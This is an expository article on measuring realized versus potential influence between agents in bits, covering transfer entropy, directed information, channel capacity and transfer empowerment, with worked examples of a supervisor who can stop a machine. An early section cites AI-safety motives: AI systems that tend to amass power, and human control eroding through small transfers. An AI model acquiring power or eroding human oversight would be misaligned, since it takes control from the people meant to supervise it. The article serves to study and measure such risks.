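# Potential and realized influence of one agent over another

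## What it means to measure one agent's influence over another

One agent influences another when its actions affect what the other later does or undergoes. Researchers in information theory and artificial intelligence measure this influence in bits, in two ways that can give very different results. Realized influence is the information that passes from the actions of a source agent, A, to the later states of a target agent, B, while both behave as they currently do. Potential influence is the most information that A could pass to B through any behaviour available to A.

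Suppose A supervises a machine, B. At each time step, A sends B one of two messages, "continue" or "stop". The line is noisy, so each message has a one in ten chance of reaching B as its opposite. B halts for the next step if it receives "stop" and runs for the next step if it receives "continue", even if it had halted before.

Now suppose A is satisfied with the machine's work and so never sends "stop". Noise still makes B halt in about one step out of ten. But A's messages never vary, so B's behavior carries no information about them, and realized influence is 0 bits. A could still convey up to 0.531 bits per message to B if it varied what it sends.

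The difference between potential and realized influence matters for tracking power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives two reasons from AI safety to measure power quantitatively. First, optimal agents tend to acquire power whatever their goals, so recognizing an AI system that is amassing power requires a way to measure it. Second, human control over such systems can erode through many small, unremarkable transfers, so it is important to know how much power people still have. A record of behaviour may miss some of this power, such as that of a supervisor who could stop a machine but has had no reason to.

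### The channel from A to B

Here, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to choose them. A's current policy is to always send "continue", but A could instead toss a coin at each step and send "stop" on tails. A state describes an agent or its surroundings at one moment. B has only two states, running and halted.

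Everything that A can do to B in one step fits into a small table of probabilities:

| A sends | B runs in the next step | B halts in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| "continue" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "stop" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Information theorists call such a table a channel and write it p(y|x), the probability of output y given input x. Here x is A's action and y is B's next state. The word comes from telephone and radio engineering, and MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, works through this table using the example of a disk drive that records one bit in ten wrongly. In the study of influence, nobody has to be trying to communicate, so the input can be a push or a price change as well as a message.

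The table reflects both the noise on the line and how reliably B obeys its messages. If B ignored them, the two rows would be identical even if the line had no noise. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make this dependence explicit in their model of a human and a robot who act at the same moment. The two actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. To obtain the human's channel, the model averages over the robot's actions, weighting each by how often the robot's policy selects it. A channel from A to B is therefore specific to B's policy.

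### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. For a variable with two values, which have probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy formula reduces to the binary entropy function, h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

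Under its present policy, A always sends the same message, so the entropy of A's action is 0. B halts with probability 0.1, so the entropy of B's next state is h(0.1) = 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits, all of which comes from the line.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowledge of one variable reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. In the example it is 0.469 bits, because B follows either message with probability 0.9. Under A's present policy H(Y) is also 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is 0.469 − 0.469 = 0. If A instead chooses its message by tossing a coin at each step, B is equally likely to run or to halt, H(Y) rises to 1 bit, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

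Other policies fall in between. If A sends "stop" with probability p, independently at each step, B halts with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The mutual information is then h(0.1 + 0.8p) − h(0.1).

| How often A sends "stop" | Probability that B halts | Entropy of B's next state (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.100 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 1% of steps | 0.108 | 0.494 | 0.025 |
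| 10% of steps | 0.180 | 0.680 | 0.211 |
| 25% of steps | 0.300 | 0.881 | 0.412 |
| 50% of steps | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.531 |
| Always | 0.900 | 0.469 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the supervisor sends "stop" at every step and keeps the machine halted nine-tenths of the time, but the mutual information is 0, the same as for a supervisor who never intervenes. This is because mutual information depends on how much B's states vary with A's actions, and in both cases A's actions do not vary. The result may look odd, since most people would call constant stopping a drastic use of power. The second row, where A intervenes once in a hundred steps, is closer to ordinary supervision. A's realized influence there is 0.025 bits, less than a twentieth of what the line would allow.

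Often an observer already knows something else, Z, and wants to find out what X adds. Conditional mutual information answers that question:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z).

If A tosses its coin only once each morning and repeats the same message all day, A's message and B's next state still share 0.531 bits when measured over many days. But an observer who sees that B is running now can already infer that today's message is 90% likely to be "continue". The observer is then as uncertain about the message as if A sent "stop" in 10% of steps, so A's message adds only 0.211 bits about B's next state once B's current state is known. Transfer entropy, the best-known measure of realized influence, is a conditional mutual information of this kind, with B's past in place of Z.

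Conditioning can also raise the figure. Suppose A again tosses its coin at every step, and let Z be a log of which messages the line garbled. An observer who knows Z can infer A's message from B's next state without error, so the conditional mutual information is a full bit. Any report of realized influence in bits is therefore incomplete without a list of the variables conditioned on.

### From mutual information to capacity

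Mutual information has two ingredients. One is the table p(y|x), and the other is p(x), the frequencies with which A chooses its actions. Channel capacity removes A's frequencies by taking the largest value that any of them could produce:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

C does not depend on A's actual habits. A supervisor who never sends "stop" and one who sends it half the time have the same capacity over the same machine. Changing the line or B does change C. With a perfect line, the capacity would be 1 bit. With a line that garbled half of all messages, it would be 0, because both rows of the table would then be 0.5 and 0.5.

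For the noisy line of the example, the maximum takes only a few steps to find. H(Y|X) is h(0.1) whatever A does, since both rows contain the same pair of numbers. Making I(X;Y) as large as possible therefore means making H(Y) as large as possible. A variable with two values cannot have an entropy above 1 bit, and it reaches 1 bit only when the values are equally likely. B halts with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, which equals 0.5 when p = 0.5. So

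C = 1 − h(0.1) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per message.

MacKay gives the general formula 1 − h(f) for a line that flips a fraction f of its inputs. The shortcut of using equal input frequencies depends on the symmetry of the table. For most channels the best frequencies are unequal, and finding them takes a numerical search.

The capacity of 0.531 bits per message limits how fast A can reliably encode choices in B's behaviour over a long run of messages. It is different from the chance that a single order succeeds, since one "stop" halts the machine with probability 0.9. If A sends the same message three times for each yes-or-no choice, and an observer of B's states takes a majority vote, the error rate falls from 10% to about 3%, but each choice takes three messages. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that, at any rate below capacity, there are long enough codes to make the error rate as small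 as one likes. Over a long enough run, A could therefore encode nearly 531 reliable yes-or-no choices in B's behaviour for every thousand messages. B only has to follow its usual policy, because an observer can decode the choices by watching it run and halt.

### Where the contrast comes from

The distinction between what an agent does and what it could do entered this literature through work on artificial life at the University of Hertfordshire. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted to measure how good a situation is for an agent without designing a new measure for every task. They noticed that money, social status and the number of available moves in a board game such as Othello all let an agent do many different things if it wants to. They proposed to measure this by the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own later sensor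 readings, and they named the quantity empowerment. They distinguished "how much the agent could do in principle", which empowerment measures, from "the actual change the agent inflicts".

Their simplest illustrations work like the supervisor's table. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control. An agent on an open grid that can stay put or move to any of four neighbouring cells can bring about five distinguishable outcomes in a single step, so its empowerment over that step is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. This value is the same even if the agent has never left its cell, as long as it could.

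The channel in these examples ends at the agent's own sensors by design. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv describe a person who can make a particular neuron fire. A neurosurgeon might notice this control, but if the person never perceives its effects, it does not count towards their empowerment. To measure influence over another agent, B, the far end of the channel must be moved to B's states, which gives a measure called transfer empowerment.

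Klyubin and colleagues also noted that mutual information and capacity differ in what they can establish about cause. Mutual information is symmetric. B's next state is as informative about A's message as the message is about B's next state, so a positive value does not show which of them drives the other. Capacity has a direction because it assumes that A can set its action at will. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, therefore require the rows of the table to describe what follows when someone intervenes and sets the action. Observed frequencies can be used only if one can rule out both a common cause of A's actions and B's states and any influence of B on A.

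As long as A, the contented supervisor, never sends "stop", a log of the system will contain no observations for the table's second row, however long it is. The log is enough to calculate the figure of 0, but calculating 0.531 requires an experiment, records from a time when A behaved differently, or reasoning from knowledge of how the line and the machine work.

Later work keeps the distinction but uses different names. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the two quantities potential and effective empowerment, credits the distinction to earlier work by Capdepuy, and warns that researchers sometimes conflate them. It compares a hiker who stays on a summit, from which many trails lead down, with one who picks a trail and descends. *Active Inference* (2026) uses an example from Polani. A footballer with the ball has great potential influence over where it goes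 next, but in front of an open goal, the wish to score leaves only one sensible option. The player's actual influence shrinks, even though nothing external rules out the other directions. The same is true of the supervisor, who has a working stop signal but no wish to use it.

In both cases the realized figure is lower than the potential one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain this in their own setting by noting that the maximum is taken over a set of behaviours that includes the agent's present one. No entry in the table of A's policies exceeds 0.531 bits. But the argument holds only if both figures refer to the same channel, and the usual ways of computing them do not always ensure this.

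The supervisor thus has two scores, 0 and 0.531, for the same relation to the same machine. What does each score measure once A and B act over many steps, respond to each other and share their surroundings with other agents? Which score, if either, measures latent power, the power that an agent holds over another but is not currently using?

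## Influence measured under the agents' current policies

The machine in the running example has no memory and follows the latest message that reaches it, whatever it did before. Most target agents are less simple. An employee who has been at a desk all morning will probably still be there in ten minutes, whether or not a manager gives instructions. A measure of realized influence over many steps therefore has to separate what A's actions add from what B's own history already predicts.

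Transfer entropy is the usual measure of influence under the agents' current policies. Thomas Schreiber derived it in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) for pairs of systems that researchers can record over time but may not understand well enough to model.

### Transfer entropy term by term

Let B′ be B's next state. Let B⁻ be B's states so far and A⁻ be A's actions so far, both including the present step. The transfer entropy from A to B is

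T(A→B) = H(B′|B⁻) − H(B′|B⁻, A⁻).

The term H(B′|B⁻) is the uncertainty about B's next state for an observer who has watched only B. If B follows a fixed routine, this term is 0, and A's actions cannot improve the prediction. The term H(B′|B⁻, A⁻) is the uncertainty for an observer who has also watched A. It comes from whatever neither history predicts, such as the noise on the supervisor's line. The difference between the two terms is the conditional mutual information I(A⁻; B′|B⁻), the number of bits by which A's actions improve the prediction of B's next state. Researchers usually keep only the last few steps of each history.

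In the running example, if A chooses each message independently, B's past carries no information about the next message. The transfer entropy then equals the plain mutual information, and the earlier formula gives its value for each rate of "stop".

| How often A sends "stop" | Entropy of A's message (bits) | Transfer entropy from A to B (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of steps | 0 | 0 |
| 2% of steps | 0.141 | 0.049 |
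| 10% of steps | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| 50% of steps | 1.000 | 0.531 |

The channel is the same in every row, and only A's policy differs. Someone who saw only the transfer entropies might think that the machine had become steadily more responsive to A from the top row to the bottom.

### Why B's past matters

Before transfer entropy, researchers often computed the mutual information between one system's present state and another's later state. Schreiber objected that two systems can share information because of a common history, without exchanging any. One of his tests used a chain of 100 sites, each of which updated its value from its own last value and that of one neighbour. At a certain coupling strength, the chain settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Neighbouring sites then had 1 bit of mutual information, because anyone who knew the state of one could tell which half of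 the cycle the other was in, but the transfer entropy was 0. Schreiber considered this the right answer, since a system in a fixed cycle produces no new information to pass on.

Conditioning on B's past can also reveal influence. Suppose the supervisor has a single button that switches the machine from running to halted or back, and tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to press it. An observer who does not know the machine's current state cannot predict its next state any better by learning whether the button was pressed, so the mutual information is 0. If the observer does know the current state, learning whether the button was pressed is enough to determine the next state, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit.

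James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, object to describing results of this kind as a flow from A to B. The bit comes from the press and the machine's state together, not from either alone. This objection is serious for tracing where information travels in a network, but it matters less for influence, because whoever holds the button still decides whether the machine changes state.

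The result also depends on how much of B's past the observer uses. When the supervisor tosses a coin only once each morning, the day's message adds 0.531 bits before the observer has seen any state, 0.211 after one state and 0.120 after two. By evening it adds almost nothing, because the observer has worked out the order from the machine's states. A's control over the machine has not weakened during the day.

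### Directed information

Adding up such terms over a run gives the directed information, which the information theorist James Massey defined in 1990. For n steps, it is

I(Aⁿ→Bⁿ) = Σ I(A₁…Aₜ; Bₜ | B₁…Bₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to n.

For the supervisor with the morning coin, the terms 0.531, 0.211, 0.120 and so on add up to almost 1 bit over a long day. One bit is the entropy of the coin toss, which is the only choice A made.

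Massey's formula differs from transfer entropy in its treatment of time. The term for Bₜ includes Aₜ, the action that A takes in the same step, whereas transfer entropy stops at Aₜ₋₁. Amblard and Michel (2009), in *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes*, split each term accordingly:

I(A₁…Aₜ; Bₜ | B₁…Bₜ₋₁) = I(A₁…Aₜ₋₁; Bₜ | B₁…Bₜ₋₁) + I(Aₜ; Bₜ | A₁…Aₜ₋₁, B₁…Bₜ₋₁).

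The first term on the right is the transfer entropy at that step, and the second is the information the two agents share within the step. If A tosses a coin for each message and B responds one step later, the second term is 0 and the directed information is the sum of the transfer entropies.

Transfer entropy therefore depends on how the record numbers the steps. Suppose a clerk enters each message under the same step number as the state it produces. For the coin-tossing supervisor, the transfer entropy drops from 0.531 bits to 0, because earlier messages carry no information about the present state. All 0.531 bits move into the same-step part, and the directed information per step is unchanged. But the same-step part is symmetric between A and B, so reading it as A's influence requires knowing from another source that A moved first.

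Directed information also works when A reacts to B. Suppose the line is cut, the machine (B) runs or halts at random with equal probability at each step, and each of A's messages repeats the machine's state from one step earlier. Over 1,000 steps, the two records share 999 bits, yet A has no effect on the machine. The directed information from A to B is 0, and all 999 bits flow from B to A. The survey *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag et al., 2026) uses a pair of sequences with the same structure to illustrate Massey's law that the mutual information between two whole records equals the directed information one way plus the sum of transfer entropies the other way. Directed information therefore never exceeds the mutual information, and the two are equal only if B's past does not affect what A does.

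The idea is older than Massey's definition. Tsur and colleagues trace it to the engineer Hans Marko, who described a conversation between two parties mathematically and applied this description to the recorded behaviour of two monkeys. In the pattern Marko called "dictator", one monkey's actions were harder to predict than the other's from what both had done before, and that monkey also passed on more information than it received. In the "hero" pattern, the two were about equally unpredictable, but one still had more influence.

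Transfer entropy is the more common choice for recorded data. Tsur and colleagues describe it as an approximation of directed information with limited memory, which makes it easier to estimate but misses slow effects. It gives a single rate per step, which summarizes a whole run only if the relationship between the agents stays constant. Directed information adds up a separate term for each step, so it can be used when that relationship changes during the run.

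### Influence on another agent's actions

The target variable can be B's action rather than B's state. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a measure of this kind to train artificial agents. An agent received the ordinary reward from a game plus a bonus for affecting what the other agents did.

To calculate the bonus, the program takes the probabilities of B's possible actions given what A did. It then computes what those probabilities would have been had A acted differently, and averages them over A's alternative actions. The bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual probabilities and the average, which measures how much the two distributions differ.

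In the example of the supervisor's machine, B's actions are running and halting. If A sends "stop" in 10% of steps, the machine halts 18% of the time on average. After a "stop" it halts with probability 0.9, far above the average, and the bonus is 1.79 bits. After a "continue" it halts with probability 0.1, and the bonus is only 0.04 bits. The average bonus, weighted by how often A sends each message, is 0.211 bits, the same as in the table. Jaques and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected bonus equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, given the situation they are in.

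The measure describes realized influence, even though it involves actions A might have taken but didn't, because the average weights each alternative by its probability under A's own policy. If A never sends "stop", then "stop" has a weight of zero, the average equals the actual probabilities, and the bonus disappears.

In one experiment, Jaques and colleagues placed an agent in a box that only a second agent could open. The second agent could instead eat from an unlimited supply of apples. It never opened the box after ordinary training, but did so in 88% of runs when trained with the bonus. The ordinarily trained agent could have released the first agent at any time, but its policy never varied in that respect, so its realized influence through the box was 0.

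In another experiment, agents sent each other symbols. An agent's influence rose above its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps, because listeners acted on a message only when it helped them. The supervisor who sends "stop" in a tenth of all steps similarly has nearly all of their influence in a few moments, and an average over a long run hides this unevenness.

### What the current policies leave out

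Over any run, the information that passes from A to B cannot exceed the entropy of A's sequence of actions. This follows from Massey's law, since directed information is at most the mutual information between the two records, and mutual information is at most the entropy of either one. A supervisor who independently sends "stop" in 2% of steps can therefore pass at most 0.141 bits per step to the machine, even if the line is perfect and the machine always obeys. Noise causes the remaining gap in the table, from 0.141 down to 0.049.

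The relevant entropy is that of the whole sequence, so an agent can vary its actions constantly and still have a transfer entropy of zero. Suppose the line is perfect and A alternates strictly between "continue" and "stop". The machine obeys each order one step later, so it alternates between running and halting. Its current state therefore determines its next one, and H(B′|B⁻) is 0. A's messages cannot reduce an uncertainty of 0, so the transfer entropy is also 0. If we did not condition on B's past, A's message and B's next state would share a full bit of information.

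In this example, a zero is misleading as a description of control, because the machine would follow at once if A broke the pattern. But a different machine, with no connection to A, could run and halt in turn on its own timer and happen to be in step with A's messages. The two machines would produce identical logs, so any calculation that uses only the log must give both the same value, and 0 is correct for the machine with the timer. The same conditioning on B's past is therefore useful in Schreiber's repeating chain and misleading in the example of the alternating supervisor.

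With the noisy line, the transfer entropy depends on how long a history the observer keeps. From one earlier state, the observer can predict the next message with 90% certainty, and the transfer entropy is 0.211 bits. From a long history, the observer can infer the pattern almost perfectly, and the transfer entropy falls towards 0. An analyst who used a short history would therefore report some influence, while a more careful analyst who used a long one would report none.

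Agents that coordinate closely can also appear to have less influence over each other than agents that coordinate badly, because each agent's own past may be enough to predict what it does next. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) discusses two processes, A and B, that copy each other perfectly at every step. Each process therefore repeats what it did two steps earlier, and the transfer entropy is 0 in both directions even though each fully determines the other. Directed information gives the same result, because it too conditions on the whole of B's past when measuring A's influence on B. In simulations of two chaotic oscillators that acted on each other, Sun and Bollt (2015, *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings*) found that the transfer entropy fell to zero in both directions at intermediate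 coupling strengths, where the oscillators moved in unison.

The measure also leaves out situations that do not arise under the current policies. Sigtermans (2019), in *Transfer entropy*, writes it as an average over channels, one for each possible past of B, weighted by how often that past occurs. Suppose the supervisor's machine sometimes overheats, and that an overheated machine takes orders over a separate, error-free line. If it is overheated in 1% of steps, and A tosses a coin for each order in those steps, they contribute 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 bits to the average. If A then fits a better fan and the machine never overheats, they contribute nothing, even though A would have just as much control as before if the machine did overheat.

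Janzing and colleagues regard this dependence on what actually happens as an advantage. They call mutual information the "factual" influence and channel capacity the "potential" influence, and they prefer the factual kind for their purpose. Capacity includes the effects of inputs that rarely or never occur, and those effects are hard to estimate from sparse data. That is a good reason to prefer factual influence if the goal is to learn how much of the observed variation in B comes from A, but not if the goal is to learn what A could do in an emergency that has not happened yet.

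### Estimating realized influence from logs

The main practical strength of these measures is that they describe what is happening and researchers can estimate them from records. Researchers do not need to run an experiment in which they tell the supervisor to send a "stop" that the work does not call for. This is useful for studying human beings or systems already in use, where records may be the only data available.

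Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) extended the method to conversation in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*. They used a language model to calculate the probability of each utterance, once with the other speaker's earlier messages and once with those messages masked. The difference estimates the transfer entropy. In 300 conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity, the estimate was 1.70 bits per token (a word or part of a word) from the persuader to the other person and 0.05 bits in the other direction. The persuader's figure was higher in 98% of the conversations.

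These numbers concern what people said next, not whether they changed their minds. Transfer entropy went down when persuaders told personal stories. Goodall and colleagues suggest that a self-contained story gives little indication of how the listener will reply, though it may still persuade. In counselling sessions, they measured more information from therapist to client in the sessions that experts had rated as poor (1.62 bits) than in the good ones (0.76 bits). This style of therapy is supposed to let the client lead, so a high figure indicated that the therapist was steering too much.

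Interpreting such results as causal requires further assumptions. Goodall and colleagues list three: the relationship between the speakers does not change during the conversation, no hidden common cause drives both of them, and the language model captures the relevant dependencies. When these assumptions are in doubt, they recommend treating the result only as a measure of prediction.

The assumption of an unchanging relationship is especially easy to violate with artificial agents that are still learning, because they usually start by acting at random and become more consistent as training goes on. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) applied a standard test to pairs of agents from separate training runs, so neither agent could have influenced the other. The test shuffles A's actions many times and reports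 influence if the real transfer entropy is higher than nearly all of the values computed from the shuffled actions. At the usual threshold, a sound test should report influence in about 5% of such pairs, but this one reported it in 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in another.

The error arises because both agents change during training. A's recent actions help show how far training has progressed, which in turn helps predict B. Shuffling across the entire run destroys this pattern, so the real record almost always scores higher than the shuffled ones. When Papadopoulos and Psannis shuffled A's actions only within short blocks of training time, the rate of false reports fell to 5.25% and 5.50% in the two games. Discarding the early part of training gave a rate of 3.05% in one game and 11.8% in the other. In a version of the first game with four learning agents instead of one, even shuffling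 within blocks led to false reports for 9.80% of the pairs that had no influence.

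## Influence maximized over the source agent's policies

Potential influence does not depend on A's current policy, so even a supervisor who never sends "stop" can score well above 0.

### Transfer empowerment

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, named this quantity transfer empowerment. They wanted a way to keep robots responsive to people that did not depend on robots understanding human language. They defined human-to-robot transfer empowerment as the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. For influence over B in general, the channel can end at B's next state, B′. In a situation r, A's transfer empowerment over B for one step is

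E(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; B′ | r).

Here r describes the agents and their surroundings at the moment A acts, and p(a) is the probability that A takes action a. The maximization varies only p(a):

| Ingredient | In the calculation | In the supervisor's case |
|---|---|---|
| A's action probabilities | Vary freely | How often A sends "stop" |
| The environment | Stays fixed | The noise on the line |
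| B's policy | Stays fixed | B halts when it receives "stop" |
| Other agents' policies | Stay fixed | A second supervisor keeps to its usual messages |
| The starting state | Stays fixed | The machine is cool, or it is overheated |

Computing E(r) therefore requires an assumption about how B behaves. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, used transfer empowerment to control a hostile character in a computer game. They could not know what the human player would do, so they assumed that the player picks each action with equal probability. The maximization still ran over the hostile character's own actions.

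Because the starting state is fixed, E(r) does not depend on how often that state occurs. For the machine that takes orders over an error-free line when it overheats, A's transfer empowerment in the overheated state is 1 bit, even if the machine overheats in only 1% of steps. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) also defines an average that weights the capacity in each state by how often that state occurs. For this machine, the average is 0.99 × 0.531 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.536 bits. A better fan that kept the machine from overheating would lower the average to 0.531 bits. The average therefore depends partly on what the agents currently do, although the capacities in it do not.

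### What the calculation ignores about A and what it keeps

Capdepuy separates an agent's controller, which turns what the agent senses into actions, from the agent's body and surroundings. The capacity is the same whether the controller is a neural network or a lookup table. Capdepuy compares this to the Carnot cycle, which sets a limit on the efficiency of heat engines without describing the parts of any engine.

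The maximization includes only policies that A can carry out with its body and the information it can use. If the supervisor's panel has two buttons, the calculation counts two messages but not a subtler one, such as "run at half speed". If the panel has no temperature gauge, A cannot choose its message based on the machine's temperature, so the maximization must exclude policies that do.

A's present policy can still affect the score through the situations it leads to. In one of Capdepuy's examples, an agent on a line of three cells can stay still or move one cell left or right. In the middle cell it can bring about three outcomes, which gives it a capacity of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. At either end it can bring about only two, which gives 1 bit. An agent that always moves left therefore ends up with 1 bit. Similarly, a supervisor who tends to wander away from the control panel has no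 transfer empowerment over the machine while away, whatever the panel can do.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

On the noisy line of the running example, A reaches capacity by sending both messages equally often, because the line garbles both at the same rate. Now suppose that "continue" always works, but "stop" halts the machine only half of the time:

| A sends | B runs in the next step | B halts in the next step |
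|---|---|---|
| "continue" | 1 | 0 |
| "stop" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If A sends "stop" with probability p, B halts with probability p/2. "Continue" leaves no uncertainty about what B will do, and "stop" leaves 1 bit, so the mutual information is h(p/2) − p. If A sends the two messages equally often, this is h(0.25) − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. A can raise this slightly by sending "stop" less often, because each "stop" makes B's behaviour noisier as well as more varied. The maximum is h(0.2) − 0.4 = 0.322 bits, at p = 0.4.

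With only two actions, a little calculus is enough to find this maximum. For larger tables, researchers generally use an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. Salge and colleagues describe how to apply it to empowerment, and the same steps work for transfer empowerment:

1. Give every action a starting probability p(a), usually the same for all.
2. Work out how often B would then end up in each state: q(b) = Σ p(a) p(b|a), summed over A's actions.
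3. For each action, compute D(a) = Σ p(b|a) log₂[p(b|a)/q(b)], summed over B's states. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between B's response to that action and B's average behaviour.
4. Average the values of D(a), weighting each by p(a). The result is the mutual information under the current probabilities.
5. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power D(a), rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

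An action with a distinctive effect on B has a high D(a), so its probability rises in the next round. As the action becomes more common, B's average behaviour moves closer to B's response to it, and D(a) falls.

In the example, B runs 75% of the time when "continue" and "stop" start with equal probabilities. After "continue", B is certain to run, so D is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415. After "stop", D is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208. The two values average 0.311 bits, as before. Step 5 multiplies the probability of "continue" by 1.333 and that of "stop" by 1.155. After rescaling, "stop" has a probability of 0.464.

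| Updates so far | Probability of "stop" | D("continue") | D("stop") | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

At the limit, both actions have the same D, so step 5 no longer changes their probabilities.

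Salge and colleagues stop after a set number of rounds, or once two successive estimates differ by less than a chosen threshold. A small difference does not show how far the estimate is from the maximum, but *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formula that can be used to check. Capacity is the smallest value that the largest D(a) can take over all choices of q. So capacity lies between the average D and the largest D in every round. In the example, it lies between 0.311 and 0.415 bits at the start, and between 0.321 and 0.345 bits after three updates.

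The choice of starting probabilities is harmless unless an action starts at 0. Salge and colleagues warn against this in a footnote, because multiplication can never raise a probability of 0. An analyst who started from the contented supervisor's actual policy would give "stop" a probability of 0 in every round. The algorithm would settle at once on 0 bits, which is A's realized influence rather than the capacity.

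### Observed, uniform and capacity-achieving distributions

Any figure for influence in bits depends on how the calculation weights A's actions. Capdepuy discusses three choices. The weights can be the frequencies with which A actually acts, they can be equal, or they can be whatever gives the highest result. For the line with the unreliable "stop", the choices compare as follows:

| Weights on A's actions | How often A sends "stop" | Mutual information (bits) |
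|---|---|---|
| Observed, contented supervisor | 0% | 0 |
| Observed, supervisor who sometimes intervenes | 10% | 0.186 |
| Uniform | 50% | 0.311 |
| Capacity-achieving | 40% | 0.322 |

Gao and colleagues illustrate the difference between observed and potential influence with a hypothetical city where very few people smoke but smoking always leads to lung cancer. Smoking accounts for little of the city's cancer, but it could cause a great deal if more people smoked. They wanted to measure how strongly one gene affects another, regardless of how often each gene state appeared in their data, because a state that is rare in one set of measurements may be common under other biological conditions.

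Uniform weights also achieve this, and here they give almost the same result as capacity. Capdepuy calls them "rather arbitrary", and Gao and colleagues show what can go wrong. Suppose an electrician adds a second "stop" button that does the same thing as the first. Uniform weights now put two-thirds of the probability on stopping, and the score drops from 0.311 to 0.252 bits. With ten identical "stop" buttons it would be 0.085 bits, although A would have lost nothing. The capacity is 0.322 bits in every case, because A can divide the same 40% among the "stop" buttons in any way. This matters in practice because the modeller often chooses the list of actions, and might count a left-hand press and a right-hand press as one action or two.

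Uniform weights can also make influence appear to grow as it passes through an intermediary. Suppose A has five buttons that signal to an assistant, who operates the line to the machine. Three of the buttons tell the assistant to send "continue" and two to send "stop". If A uses the five buttons equally, the assistant sends "stop" 40% of the time, and A's uniform score over the machine is 0.322 bits. The assistant's uniform score is only 0.311 bits, even though A can affect the machine only through the assistant. Measured by capacity, A and the assistant both have 0.322 bits of influence over the machine.

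Gao and colleagues turn these intuitions into a list of requirements for a measure of potential influence, and prove that capacity meets all of them, though not that it is the only measure that does. One requirement is that the measure should depend only on the range of outcomes the source can bring about. On the line with the unreliable "stop", A can set the probability that B halts anywhere between 0 and 0.5. A third button that sent one of the two messages at random would not extend this range, so it would leave the capacity unchanged. If a repair made "stop" work nine times out of ten, the range would extend to 0.9 and the capacity would rise to 0.763 bits.

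A's habits can still affect the calculation when A's actions vary continuously, like the force of a push. Without a limit on the force, A could send an unlimited amount of information through any fixed level of noise, so researchers limit the average squared size of the action. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses such a limit when defining empowerment for a single agent, and a method called water-filling divides the permitted effort among the directions in which the agent can act. Gao and colleagues set the limit to the average in the recorded data. If A's recorded pushes have the same average squared size as the noise, the standard formula ½ log₂(1 + signal/noise) gives 0.5 bits. If A could push ten times as hard and the limit reflected that, the formula would give 3.33 bits. Basing the limit on recorded data would therefore give a low score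 for potential influence to a strong agent that has always pushed gently.

Capacity is also hard to estimate when A rarely takes some of its actions. Suppose a log of 1,000 steps contains ten "stop" messages, each of which had an even chance of halting the machine. In about a third of such logs, the machine halts at most three times or at least seven. An analyst would estimate the capacity at 0.18 bits from three halts and 0.50 bits from seven, even though the machine and the line are the same.

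### Actual and potential causes in biology

Philosophers of biology have debated a similar choice of weights in asking whether anything sets genes apart from the many other causes at work in a cell. One proposal is that genes are unusually specific causes, meaning they allow fine control over their effects, as a dimmer allows finer control over a light than an on-off switch does.

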